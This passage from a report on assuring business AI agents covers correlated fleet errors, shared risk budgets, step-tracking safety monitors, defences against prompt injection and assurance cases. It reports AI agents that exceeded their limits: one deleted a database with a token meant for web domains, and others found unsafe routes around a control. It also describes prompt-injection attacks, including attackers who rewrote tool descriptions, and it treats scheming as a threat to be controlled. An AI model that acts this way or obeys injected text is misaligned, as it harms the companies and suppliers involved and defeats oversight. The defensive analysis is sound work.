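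A fleet can also cause a large loss even when no agent malfunctions. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents for a company willing to risk $250,000 in a day. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000. When a price alert gave all of them a reason to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the total exposure averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. The same checks kept total exposure within the limit for ten agents, but with 1,000 agents it reached 48 times the limit.

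Adding agents does not average out an error they share. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this as a formula. If the errors of *N* agents each have variance σ², and pairs of agents have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues asked seven language models to make trading decisions in 64 scenarios. They defined error as the part of each decision not explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. A single model's error had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models would still leave a variance of at least 0.010.

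The more capable models in that test had more strongly correlated errors. In simulated markets, these models moved prices closer to true values when their information was accurate. When every agent read the same misleading commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The researchers ran each market condition only five times with accurate information and three times with the shared commentary, and they leave open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of work.

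*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from several companies may not help much, because they also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. In one dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

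Some of this agreement may arise because certain questions are hard for every model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement depends on what the analyst assumes independent models would do. These studies also measured wrong answers, not harmful actions by business agents. A second provider may therefore not protect a company against a misjudgement that both providers' models share, though it does protect against a faulty update that affects only one provider.

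*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves, within its model, that adding agents cannot reduce a fleet's worst losses below a certain minimum if the agents share a foundation model. In the example above, spreading the same 50,000 tasks over 100 agents would still leave 500 failures in the bad year. The two Federal Reserve researchers, writing in a personal capacity, argue that only prevention, not monitoring, can lower this minimum. Their argument assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action, but it might stop a payment that is held for approval. The paper's numbers are illustrative and do not come from real deployments.

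### When acceptable steps combine into a violation

Risk also builds up within a task. If each of 20 steps has a one in 1,000 chance of causing harm, the task has about a 2% chance. But this calculation leaves out harm that arises only when steps are combined. For example, an invoice agent might read suppliers' bank details, copy them into a working file and email the file to an outside accountant. A check on each step alone could allow all three, although together they leak data.

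*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a method meant to predict such violations. It tracks the most sensitive data an agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules use this information to assign the agent one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that reaches "violated" stays there, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

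The researchers then counted how often agents moved from one level to another. They used the counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. From "mild", an agent had a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to "elevated" and a 13% chance of going straight to "violated". From "elevated", the chance of a violation at the next step was 7%. The chance that an agent at "mild" commits a violation within two steps is therefore

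0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 24%.

Within five steps, it reaches 46%.

The study consisted of 357 runs across 40 simulated tasks, all with Claude Sonnet, and the figures above come from 285 of those runs. Results varied greatly by type of task.

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
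| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that uses a separate Markov chain for each type of task and intervenes when the predicted chance of a violation gets too high. On 72 held-out runs, it detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs.

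A much simpler rule, flagging every communication and data-handling task before it begins, would do about as well as the monitor. Across all 357 runs, it would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The experiment is therefore good evidence that the type of task matters, but weak evidence that tracking each step improves detection. The monitor still has the practical advantage of letting the early steps of a risky task go ahead.

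The label "violated" is also broad, because the method records that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but does not check whether the email contained any of it. An agent that removed the private details would still be counted, so the 100% rate for communication tasks may be too high. The paper's conclusion that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation comes from a model in which risk can accumulate indefinitely, whereas real tasks end.

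A company can act on the main finding without building a Markov chain model. Once an agent has read bank details, the company could require approval for any message the agent sends outside the company in the same session, and have the approver check what the message contains.

### What a failed attempt erases

When an agent can try again, the risk depends on whether it keeps its progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines this for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether an agent could set up its own infrastructure. In these tests, success is the unwanted outcome, and a "clean sheet" is a record with no successes.

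Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues take their example from a 2024 evaluation of two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. Each model made ten attempts at each milestone, starting from a prepared state just before it, and failed all 40. From these results, the researchers calculated how many more attempts at individual milestones a model could make while keeping its chance of completing the whole task at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

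Forty failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 8.8% at each milestone, if the rate is the same at all four. Suppose every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. It then needs four successes in a row, and the chance of that from any given starting point is

0.088⁴ ≈ 0.00006.

In *B* attempts, such a run could start at *B* − 3 points, so the chance of at least one is at most about 0.00006 × (*B* − 3). This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

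If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them. Its chance of finishing is about 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after eleven. The same clean record therefore supports only ten attempts in this case, compared with 169 in the first.

Both results assume that the agent must pass the milestones in order and has no other route to the goal. They also assume that its chance of success in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever happened earlier. The test does not check this, and the paper cites research in which milestone tests understated how often agents completed whole tasks.

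The second assumption would fail if success at different milestones had a shared cause. Suppose a hidden condition is present in 10% of cases, and every attempt succeeds with it and fails without it. Multiplying the success rates for two milestones would give a 1% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 10%.

The figures of 169 and ten do not apply to ordinary business agents, but the distinction suggests another reason to discard an agent's sandbox after each session. Less progress towards a harmful result can then carry over to the next.

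### Spending from a shared risk allowance

Unlike a spending cap, a risk budget limits how much lasting harm a group of agents may risk, and every agent draws on the same allowance. The version that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose works as follows:

1. The company sets an allowance for a period, such as a day.
2. Before an action, software outside the model estimates the loss that could remain after any refund or repair, and reserves that amount.
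3. If the action goes ahead, the reservation becomes a charge. If someone cancels the action, the amount returns to the allowance.
4. If an action would exceed the allowance, the software refuses it or refers it to a person. It can also narrow what agents may do as the allowance runs low.

Suppose several invoice agents share an allowance of $1,000 a day.

| Proposed payment | Charge | Response | Allowance left |
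|---|---|---|---|
| $900 to a regular supplier | $200 | Allow | $800 |
| $900 to another regular supplier | $200 | Allow | $600 |
| $900 to a supplier added last week | $900 | Refer to an employee | $600 |
| $300 to a regular supplier | $70 | Allow | $530 |

All four payments are within the $1,000 cap on a single payment. The budget treats the third differently because the company could probably recover a mistaken payment from a regular supplier but might not from a new one.

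In the purchasing simulation, a budget of this kind kept all 300 runs within the company's limit, but it allowed only 14% of the orders prompted by the price alert, many of which may have been good purchases. An automatic stop that acted once losses reached the limit was less effective. When its information arrived 50 time steps late, losses ended at 2.2 times the limit.

The budget limits losses only if the charge for each action is accurate. If software classes an irreversible payment as refundable, or a common cause makes losses larger than the amounts charged, the real loss can exceed the budget even though the recorded charges stay within it.

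*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a budget for the probability of harm. The chance that at least one of several actions causes harm is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even when the actions tend to fail together. A budget of 1% therefore covers five actions that each have a 0.2% chance of causing harm.

Wang's design is for agents that create other agents. Helpers that work in a sandbox cost nothing from the risk budget, and the charge comes only when one of them receives authority to act outside it. If each agent with authority passes it to an average of *R* others, and *R* is below 1, the expected number of agents with authority is

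1 / (1 − *R*).

That is two agents when *R* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If each agent has a small, independent chance of causing harm, the total risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. A defect they all share adds a minimum risk that making each agent safer cannot remove.

A risk score that is right on average can still be too low for the actions it is applied to. Suppose half of all proposed payments are safe and the other half each have a 2% chance of causing harm. A model that scores every payment at 1% is correct on average. But if agents handle the safe payments themselves and request authority only for the risky ones, every payment counted against the budget has a 2% chance of causing harm and is scored at 1%, so the budget runs out half as fast as it should.

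### Risk scores compared with simple counts

Two tested systems keep a running total of risk during a task. One adds up risk scores, while the other mostly counts the agent's actions.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples 200 possible results of each proposed action before the agent takes it. The system scores each result using fixed rules and a language model, then compares an estimate based on the worst 5% with the task's remaining budget. If the estimate is below the remaining budget, the step goes ahead. If it equals the remaining budget, the step goes ahead and the task then ends. If it is higher, the system rejects the step and asks for an alternative. After about three failed retries, it ends the task with a safe reply.

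Looking at the worst results matters because most results are harmless and an average can hide a rare disaster. When Pan and colleagues used the average instead, the success rate of prompt injections placed directly in requests to GPT-5.2 rose from 48% to 78%. Across four models, the full system cut the success rate from 77% to 45% for direct injections and from 49% to 30% for attacks hidden in outside content. Many attacks still succeeded, though the system did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed.

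*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) relies on quantities that software can measure. A language model reads the user's request and extracts limits, such as permitted email recipients, a maximum for each transfer or a total number of messages. The system also learns from past runs of similar tasks which tools they need, how many tool calls they make, how many of those calls change something, and how much text they process. Ordinary code then does all the checking.

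RATION blocks any action that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool that is not on the list. It also sets a threshold for each learned total, at a level that 95% of past runs stayed below. An agent that reaches a threshold must reconsider its next action but can still continue. The threshold then rises by half, so a threshold of 20 calls becomes 30, then 45, then about 68.

The researchers added these controls one at a time on two sets of tasks that contained prompt injections.

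| Controls in use | Attacks that succeeded, telecom tasks | Attacks that succeeded, open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Stated limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Stated totals added | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| List of permitted tools added | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Learned thresholds added | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Most of the protection came from limits on single actions. Running totals helped more on the open-ended tasks, but the learned thresholds also reduced the share of those tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. A company should therefore state recipients and amounts clearly before it invests in learned thresholds.

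Both research groups used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with hidden attacks.

| | Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety | RATION |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
| Attacks that succeeded | 47.5%, falling to 3.9% | 62.5%, falling to 0% |
| Tasks completed under the system | 63.3% | 76.9% |
| Extra cost | 2.34 times the computation | About 1.3 times the text, measured on telecom tasks |

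The two systems can't be ranked directly because the models differ, but RATION's counts have the advantage of being checkable by an auditor, while a score of 12 has no meaning outside the system that produced it. With GPT-4o, Pan and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 36.7% of harmless cases as risky and missed 3.9% of risky ones. The system's rules raise the score when a tool's name contains words such as "payment" or "email", so an invoice agent could use up its budget through routine work.

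Pan and colleagues tested the effect of scoring errors by randomly changing 10% of the scores. The attack success rate barely changed, though the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. Random errors tend to cancel out over 200 samples, but the test did not cover a scorer that underrates the same kind of action in every sample.

Counts can't distinguish one wrong payment from one correct payment. RATION also needs representative past runs, and its protection weakened when attackers could study it and adapt. They raised their success rate on telecom tasks to as much as 15.7% by changing the descriptions of the agent's tools. Restoring trusted descriptions before each run cut that rate to 1.2%.

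### When the model changes

All the estimates so far assume the agent stays the same. An updated model may behave differently, so a clean record from the old version is weaker evidence about the new one.

Suppose the old version failed once in 10,000 tasks, and the company sees a 5% chance that the new one fails once in 100. The expected failure rate is now

(0.95 × 0.0001) + (0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0006.

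Over 50,000 tasks, the expected number of failures is about 30 instead of five, and the small chance of a bad update accounts for 25 of them. An update also reaches every agent that uses the model, so a bad one creates the kind of shared fault that caused the second fleet's terrible year.

An update can make a model safer or less safe. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight releases from four model families on harmful requests. From the older to the newer releases, the success rate of these requests rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, but fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen.

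A company may not know about an update, because providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) warns. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a likely case. In May 2026, GPT-4o, acting as an evaluator, had a clear effect on another agent's preferences, but eight repeats in June with the same dated version of the model showed none. The researchers inferred a silent update, but they report no confirmation from OpenAI.

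Overall scores can also hide important changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several Claude models on a small set of programming tasks. Database and login functions stayed stable across versions, but tasks that required a fixed data format often broke. With one model, a database function that had passed every test failed a security check the next day.

*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple first measurement. The company runs the old and new versions on the same set of requests and records whether each one answers, declines, refers the request to a person or authorises an action. The share of requests with a different outcome is

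*D* = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome].

If 20 of 1,000 test invoices have a different outcome under the new version, *D* is 2%, and an employee can inspect those 20. Some of the changes may be improvements. *D* doesn't change if the new version authorises $4,000 where the old one authorised $400, because both outcomes count as authorising a payment, so the company must also check amounts and recipients.

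*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its model version changes until it passes validation again, with no exceptions for the two highest-risk classes. This would protect a payments agent well, but the company would need another way to do the agent's work after each update from its provider. An unannounced update would not trigger the rule, so the company should also repeat a fixed set of tests on a regular schedule.

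Evidence about an old version keeps some value if the company has good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes statistical methods that let engineers use an older system's record when other evidence suggests that its replacement is an improvement. A higher benchmark score reported by the provider is not enough, because a model can improve on average but get worse at the task the company relies on.

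Moving a few agents to the new version first limits the harm from a bad update, provided the rest can stay on the old version. But a short trial reveals only large changes, just as a small test with no failures proves little about rare failures.

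## How does a company argue that its deployment is acceptable?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It sets out the company's reasons for accepting the system's risk, because an estimate of that risk does not settle whether the company should accept it. Two companies may each expect five wrong payments a year, yet only one may have good reasons for letting an agent pay its bills.

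A very small safety case might begin with the claim that an agent cannot pay more than $500 at a time. The argument is that the payment software rejects larger amounts, whatever the agent requests. The evidence is a test in which the software rejected a payment of $501. Nobody tested other currencies, however, so the software might allow a payment of 500 pounds, which is worth more than $500. Safety engineers call a specific doubt like this a defeater, and a good case lists any that remain unresolved.

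The method comes from hazardous industries. In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea led to 167 deaths. A public inquiry then recommended that each operator make a documented case that its own installation was safe, because following general rules had not been enough.

### The closest published example

No company appears to have published a complete assurance case for a business agent it uses. The closest example is a partial case for an invented company, RobotCorp, which wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work beside people. It appears in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

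Their main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They allot half of that risk to human malice, a quarter to the agent's mistakes and a quarter to scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal of its own. They developed only the scheming part of the argument in detail. It relies mainly on physical limits built into the robots and on checks that stop harmful code from reaching them.

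The team withdrew one argument it had inherited from a Google DeepMind safety case, that oversight designed for employees would work equally well on an AI system. No measurement could have disproved this, and "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case". The team replaced it with a claim RobotCorp could test by planting harmful code changes and counting how many its checks find.

Most of the evidence is still marked "to be gathered", and the team lists 18 defeaters. One is that nobody derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. The case also allows a 1 in 40,000 chance of harm from scheming but allots all of it to harm through the robots' code, which leaves nothing for harm the agent might do directly in RobotCorp's own systems.

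Writing the case changed the team's question from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should pay for more controls and evidence.

A company might use the following five arguments in its own case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparison, risk and conformity with standards among its types of argument.

### Enforced limits cap the loss

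A company does not need to know how often its agent will err if software caps the damage its errors can do. The cap still holds after a prompt injection, a bad model update or an unforeseen mistake. It is therefore the best argument available to a company with little test data.

However, a cap covers only the kind of harm it measures, and only if it works as the company believes. An agent deleted a database using a token that PocketOS's founder had created to manage web domains. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends testing limits in the running system. For example, a policy may specify read-only access while the agent's credential also allows changes.

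### The agent does no worse than the process it replaces

Employees also make mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier, so a company that rejects an agent for its errors may keep a process that produces more of them. The fairest way to compare the agent with employees is to give both the same work and count the same kinds of errors. A company can do this safely in shadow mode, where the agent processes real cases but its decisions have no effect.

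*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes such a trial at a Vietnamese bank. In 27 customer applications, the agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The trial was large enough to reveal a common fault but too small to show that the agent was as good as the staff, since even 27 cases without an error would be consistent with an error rate of about 10%.

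Anthropic used a comparative argument to justify making auto mode, an automated permission check, the default in Claude Code for most paid plans in August 2026. The company asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", and found that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

The conclusion depends on which user auto mode is compared with. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands and the human testers missed 86%, so switching to auto mode would cut the typical tester's misses to about an eighth. For a careful reviewer who catches 95%, switching would more than double the misses, from 5% to 11%. Few people may sustain that level of care through a working day, but a company that has such reviewers cannot rely on a comparison with average ones. Anthropic says that auto mode does not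 eliminate risk and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The comparison also applies to one product. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on several plans, and noted that its published data came only from Claude Code. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes that evidence about one deployment should never count towards another. Hsu and colleagues would let a company use a vendor's results to supplement evidence about its own deployment, but never to replace it.

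Even a fair comparison of averages leaves out the risk that copies of an agent, unlike clerks, will all make the same mistake at once.

### Measured risk is below a set tolerance

A company can decide how much harm it will tolerate, test the agent, and deploy it only if the risk is below that limit even after allowing for uncertainty. Setting the limit before the test prevents managers from choosing one that the agent has already met. *AI-GRACE* (2026) lists what the company should write down in advance: the claim, the test method, the result that counts as a pass, the population and workload, the agent's version, and how to treat uncertainty.

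An agent can score well overall and still have a serious fault. Suppose a fraudster has changed the bank details on one invoice in 1,000. An agent that pays all of those invoices and handles every other one correctly is 99.9% accurate, but it fails to stop any of the fraud. The company therefore needs a separate tolerance for each serious kind of harm.

It also needs to measure whole tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. In one of them, a control blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues say the result needs independent replication, but it is a good reason not to treat a control's block rate as a measure of the deployment's risk.

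A test cannot show that the tolerance itself is reasonable, so the company has to explain why it would accept five wrong payments a year but not 50. RobotCorp's case included no such explanation for its tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

### Further reduction would cost far more than it saves

British safety engineers call this argument ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". A company keeps adding controls until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.

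Suppose an agent's expected payment losses are $2,000 a year. Having a second employee review every payment would cost $40,000 a year and halve the losses, saving $1,000. Even if the true losses were ten times the estimate, the review would save only $10,000. The company can therefore justify skipping the review even if its loss estimate is far off, which is useful when the attempt rate is little better than a guess.

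A company that argues that reducing a risk further would be too expensive has to consider every practical control, including the cheap ones. For example, if one in 500 requests to change a supplier's bank details is fraudulent and each fraud would cost $20,000, phoning the supplier to check could save up to $40 per request on average. If the call costs $10, a company that skips it cannot say that further reduction is too expensive.

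A cost-benefit argument also has to include losses that fall on other people. A company that counts only its own losses will conclude that too many controls aren't worth their cost. RobotCorp's team could not use this argument because it had estimated neither the cost of the controls nor the value of faster programming.

### The company followed recognised standards

Standards include lessons from many organisations' failures and stop a company from inventing lenient rules for itself. An outside auditor can also check whether the company followed the standards.

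But a company can conform to a standard and still have an unsafe agent. Hsu and colleagues point out that certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers the organisation's management system, not the behaviour of any particular agent. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, a standard for assurance cases, requires a case to have a main claim, a systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. It sets no requirements for the quality of these parts, so a weak case that included them all would conform.

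Following a standard may matter in court, as the next section discusses. But it helps show that a deployment's risk is acceptable only if the company can link a requirement of the standard to a particular harm and show that the required control works on its own agent.

### A case for a small invoice agent

Suppose a company limits its invoice agent to $500 a payment and 20 payments a day. Every day, an employee compares the agent's log with the bank statement and the invoices. The company wants to claim that, for the next month, the current version of the agent is acceptable for paying suppliers already on file.

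It starts with the cap. The most the agent can lose through payments before the next check is

20 × $500 = $10,000.

As with any daily cap, this holds over a weekend only if the allowance stays frozen until the employee signs off on the last day's payments. Otherwise the agent could misspend $30,000 between Friday morning and Monday's check.

The check also has to find the error. An employee will probably notice a bill that the agent paid twice, but a forged invoice may match both the log and the bank statement. A fraudster who collected $480 a week this way would take nearly $25,000 a year while the agent stayed well below its daily limit.

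Some harms do not involve a wrong payment. The agent could email 1,200 suppliers' bank details to a stranger, or pay a $400 renewal invoice and thereby commit the company to another 36 months of a subscription, at a total cost of $14,400. Khoo and colleagues' framework can help a company spot harms like these because it treats business transactions, official communications and data management as separate capabilities with their own risks.

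A fuller case therefore needs more claims.

| Claim | Evidence the company needs | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Payments can lose at most $10,000 before the next check | The payment software rejects a $501 payment, a 21st payment, and any payment before the last sign-off | An administrator could raise the limits |
| The daily check finds wrong payments | An employee finds planted duplicates, wrong amounts and forged invoices | A new kind of forgery may look genuine |
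| Money goes only to suppliers' real accounts | Records of phone calls that confirmed each account | The employee may have called a number the fraudster supplied |
| Suppliers' data stays inside the company | The network blocks a test upload, and a person approves each outgoing message | The approver may overlook data in a long message |
| The agent cannot create new commitments | The payment software rejects invoices without an approved order, and the agent cannot sign contracts | An old order may cover an unwanted renewal |
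| The company can stop the agent and correct its records | Results of a recent stop drill | Money may be gone before anyone acts |
| The benefit justifies the remaining risk | Hours saved in a trial, minus the time spent on checks | Real invoices may need more correction than those in the trial |

Evidence for different claims may rest on the same assumption. If the payment software and the employee both check account numbers against the supplier record, a fraudster who has altered that record gets past both. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes of failure. A phone call to a number from the original contract helps because it does not rely on the altered record.

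If evidence is missing or a test fails, the company can redesign the agent, strengthen the controls, narrow the agent's scope or decide not to deploy it, according to *AI-GRACE*. For example, if the test upload gets out, the company could let the agent draft payments without access to the mailbox or the internet until it has fixed the network.

### Who accepts the remaining risk?

The person who accepts a risk should have authority over what the company could lose and should answer for the result. A finance director may be able to accept the risk of a $10,000 payment loss. But whoever is responsible for privacy must agree to the risk of leaking suppliers' data, and someone with authority to sign contracts must agree to the risk of unwanted ones. The agent's vendor and the team that built it should supply evidence but not make the decision, because both have an interest in approval.

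Hsu and colleagues propose that a named owner sign a short profile of each agent. The profile would state what the agent may and may not do, which tests it must pass, and how strong the evidence is. The evidence has three levels: the company's own description, tests by the company, and tests by an independent assessor. The profile as a whole would be rated at the level of its weakest part, so an independent test of the agent's permissions could not make up for an untested claim that people review its actions carefully.

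Approval means little if the person signing does not understand the case. Barrett and colleagues suggest that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason from it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge it and revise it. For example, the finance director might have to predict what the agent and its controls would do with a forged invoice that arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday. Decision-makers would also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. The team designed tests of this kind for RobotCorp but has not tried them on anyone.

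The signer also needs to see the unresolved doubts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that someone assess, communicate and accept the risk associated with each one. It criticises Google DeepMind for not measuring the remaining risks in its case or explaining why they were acceptable.

### Why the people affected may disagree

A missing $400 is negligible for a large company that makes thousands of payments, but it could be a week's income for a sole trader who is waiting for just one. The company also receives all the savings from the agent, while its suppliers share the risk of a leak and may not know that an agent handles their data.

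What counts as unacceptable harm depends heavily on who defines it. RobotCorp's definition covers any death, more than one casualty, or a loss of more than $10 million. If a robot injured a single worker without killing them, the harm would meet none of these criteria, though the worker might well call it unacceptable.

A company can narrow this gap by telling suppliers that an agent processes their invoices, giving them a person to contact about a missing payment, and promising to cover losses the agent causes. It can also ask suppliers which harms matter most to them, since they might care more about late payments than about the duplicate payments that worry the finance director.

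### Changes that reopen the case

An assurance case applies to one configuration of an agent, and it can become invalid even if no one edits it. Hsu and colleagues propose giving each profile an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it. The profiles in their two worked examples last at most a month.

For the invoice agent, the list might look like this.

| Change or event | What the company has to check again |
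|---|---|
| A new model, prompt or harness | How often the agent attempts harmful actions, and how many pass its guardrail |
| A new tool or wider access | Every claim about what the agent can read, change or contact |
| Higher limits or more agents | The largest possible loss, and whether one employee can still check every payment |
| A new country or type of invoice | Whether the tests covered that kind of work |
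| A new owner | Whether that person understands and accepts the risk |
| A wrong payment that the daily check missed | The claim about the check, and every claim that relies on it |

Parts of the company's case still hold after a model update. The payment software enforces the $10,000 cap, so the cap still applies as long as nobody changes that software. But an estimate of how often the agent tries to pay the wrong supplier depends on the model and has to be redone. A company that bases its case on enforced limits will therefore have less to retest after each update.

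The agent can often do useful work in the meantime. At RobotCorp, an updated agent may propose code but may not add it to the product until the agent passes the tests again. An updated invoice agent could draft payments for an employee to send.

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of checks on a schedule and after changes to an agent's model, sources, permissions or tools. These checks are narrower than a full case because they mostly confirm that the agent can still reach its sources, call its tools and handle some representative tasks.

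### What CAGE-1 adds

Sure's CAGE-1 framework is used to decide whether a company's agent is ready for use. It scores the agent in 12 areas, including authority, tool safety, human oversight and behaviour after a failure. Scores run from 0 for an uncontrolled area to 4 for one where the company enforces, monitors and records its controls and can replay past decisions. An agent should score at least 3 in every high-risk area before it enters production. The result is a written decision to approve, restrict, fix, reject or keep monitoring the agent.

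Sure's most useful addition is "Prebind Assurance", a test of whether controls act before an action takes effect. In Sure's example of a $75,000 payment, the tester confirms that the system holds the unapproved payment and records why. The tester then adds the approval, repeats the request and confirms that the payment goes through. The second step matters because a system that blocks every payment would pass the first.

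The scores do not measure how often a control fails. A guardrail that misses 17% of harmful actions could still score 4 if the company enforces it, monitors it and keeps good records. CAGE-1 is therefore better at revealing a missing control than at showing that the remaining risk is small.

Nobody appears to have tested CAGE-1 in practice. The payment example uses an invented company and invented scores, which rise to 4 in six of seven areas once the framework's controls are in place. Sure suggests trying the framework on three to five agents but reports no results.

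### What the assume-guarantee proposal adds

A different proposal aims for a probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. They divide the work among three layers:

- Before the agent acts, the first layer checks that its plan matches the user's wishes and the rules.
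- Once the agent has information about its surroundings, the second checks that conditions are ones in which it may act.
- While the agent acts, the third keeps each movement or operation within safe limits.

Each layer guarantees something, with a stated probability, as long as its assumptions hold. Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. For an agent that pays invoices, the first layer might check that the user asked for the payment, the second that the supplier's account is confirmed and current, and the third that the amount sent matches the invoice.

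A task is safe only if all three guarantees hold, so its probability is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃,

where *p*₂ is the second layer's success rate when the first has succeeded, and *p*₃ is the third layer's when both others have. For an imaginary care robot, Bensalem and colleagues use 95%, 94% and 96%, which gives 85.7%. If a company knows only how often each layer fails overall, it can add up those rates to find the worst case. With failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, safety is at least 77%.

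Here each layer covers a different problem, so a strong layer cannot make up for a weak one. Two guardrails that look for the same harm are different, because one can catch what the other misses. If the second layer's success rate fell from 90% to 75%, the worst case would fall to 62%, and raising the other two layers to 99% would raise it only to 73%.

The robot's numbers are illustrative and would be far too low for payments. At 85.7%, an agent that makes 20 payments a day would make about three unsafe ones.

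One of the paper's formulas, which Bensalem and colleagues present as giving a minimum level of safety, is also wrong. It starts from the worst case and adds the chance that each pair of layers fails together, so it counts a task as safe when all three layers fail. In their example it gives 83.0%, while the exact calculation from the same inputs gives 82.6%. A company that used the result as a minimum would overstate the safety of its agent.

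No one has shown that a company can measure the probabilities for a real agent, and Bensalem and colleagues call their formulas a "certification target rather than deployable certificates". Each step in an agent's work depends on earlier ones, which breaks the assumptions behind standard statistical methods, and layers that share a model may fail together. A company would also have to estimate the probabilities again whenever the model changes, and the design does not yet cover several agents working together.

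The first layer is also limited because software can check a plan against a policy only after someone has turned the policy into precise rules. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models preserved the meaning of only 25% to 34% of plain-language descriptions when translating them into a formal planning language. The review found no system that offers a formally grounded safety guarantee for an agent's whole task.

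A company can still borrow the idea of writing down the assumptions behind each control. The invoice agent's $10,000 cap works only if every payment goes through the software that enforces it. If the agent also has a company card, the cap does not limit spending on the card.

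## What do laws, courts, standards and insurers expect?

A company that considers its agent acceptable may still have to convince a regulator, judge, customer or insurer, and each looks for different evidence.

| Source of the expectation | What the company has to show about its agent | What can happen if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | That it carried out specific duties, such as assigning a trained person to oversee the agent | A fine or an order to stop |
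| Negligence claim | That it took reasonable care to prevent the harm | Damages |
| Contract | That it did what it promised, such as having a person approve each message | Damages or a lost customer |
| Voluntary standard | That it meets the standard's requirements | No certificate |
| Insurance policy | That the policy covers the loss, and that what it told the insurer about its controls was true | An unpaid claim |

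### Which agents count as high-risk under the EU AI Act

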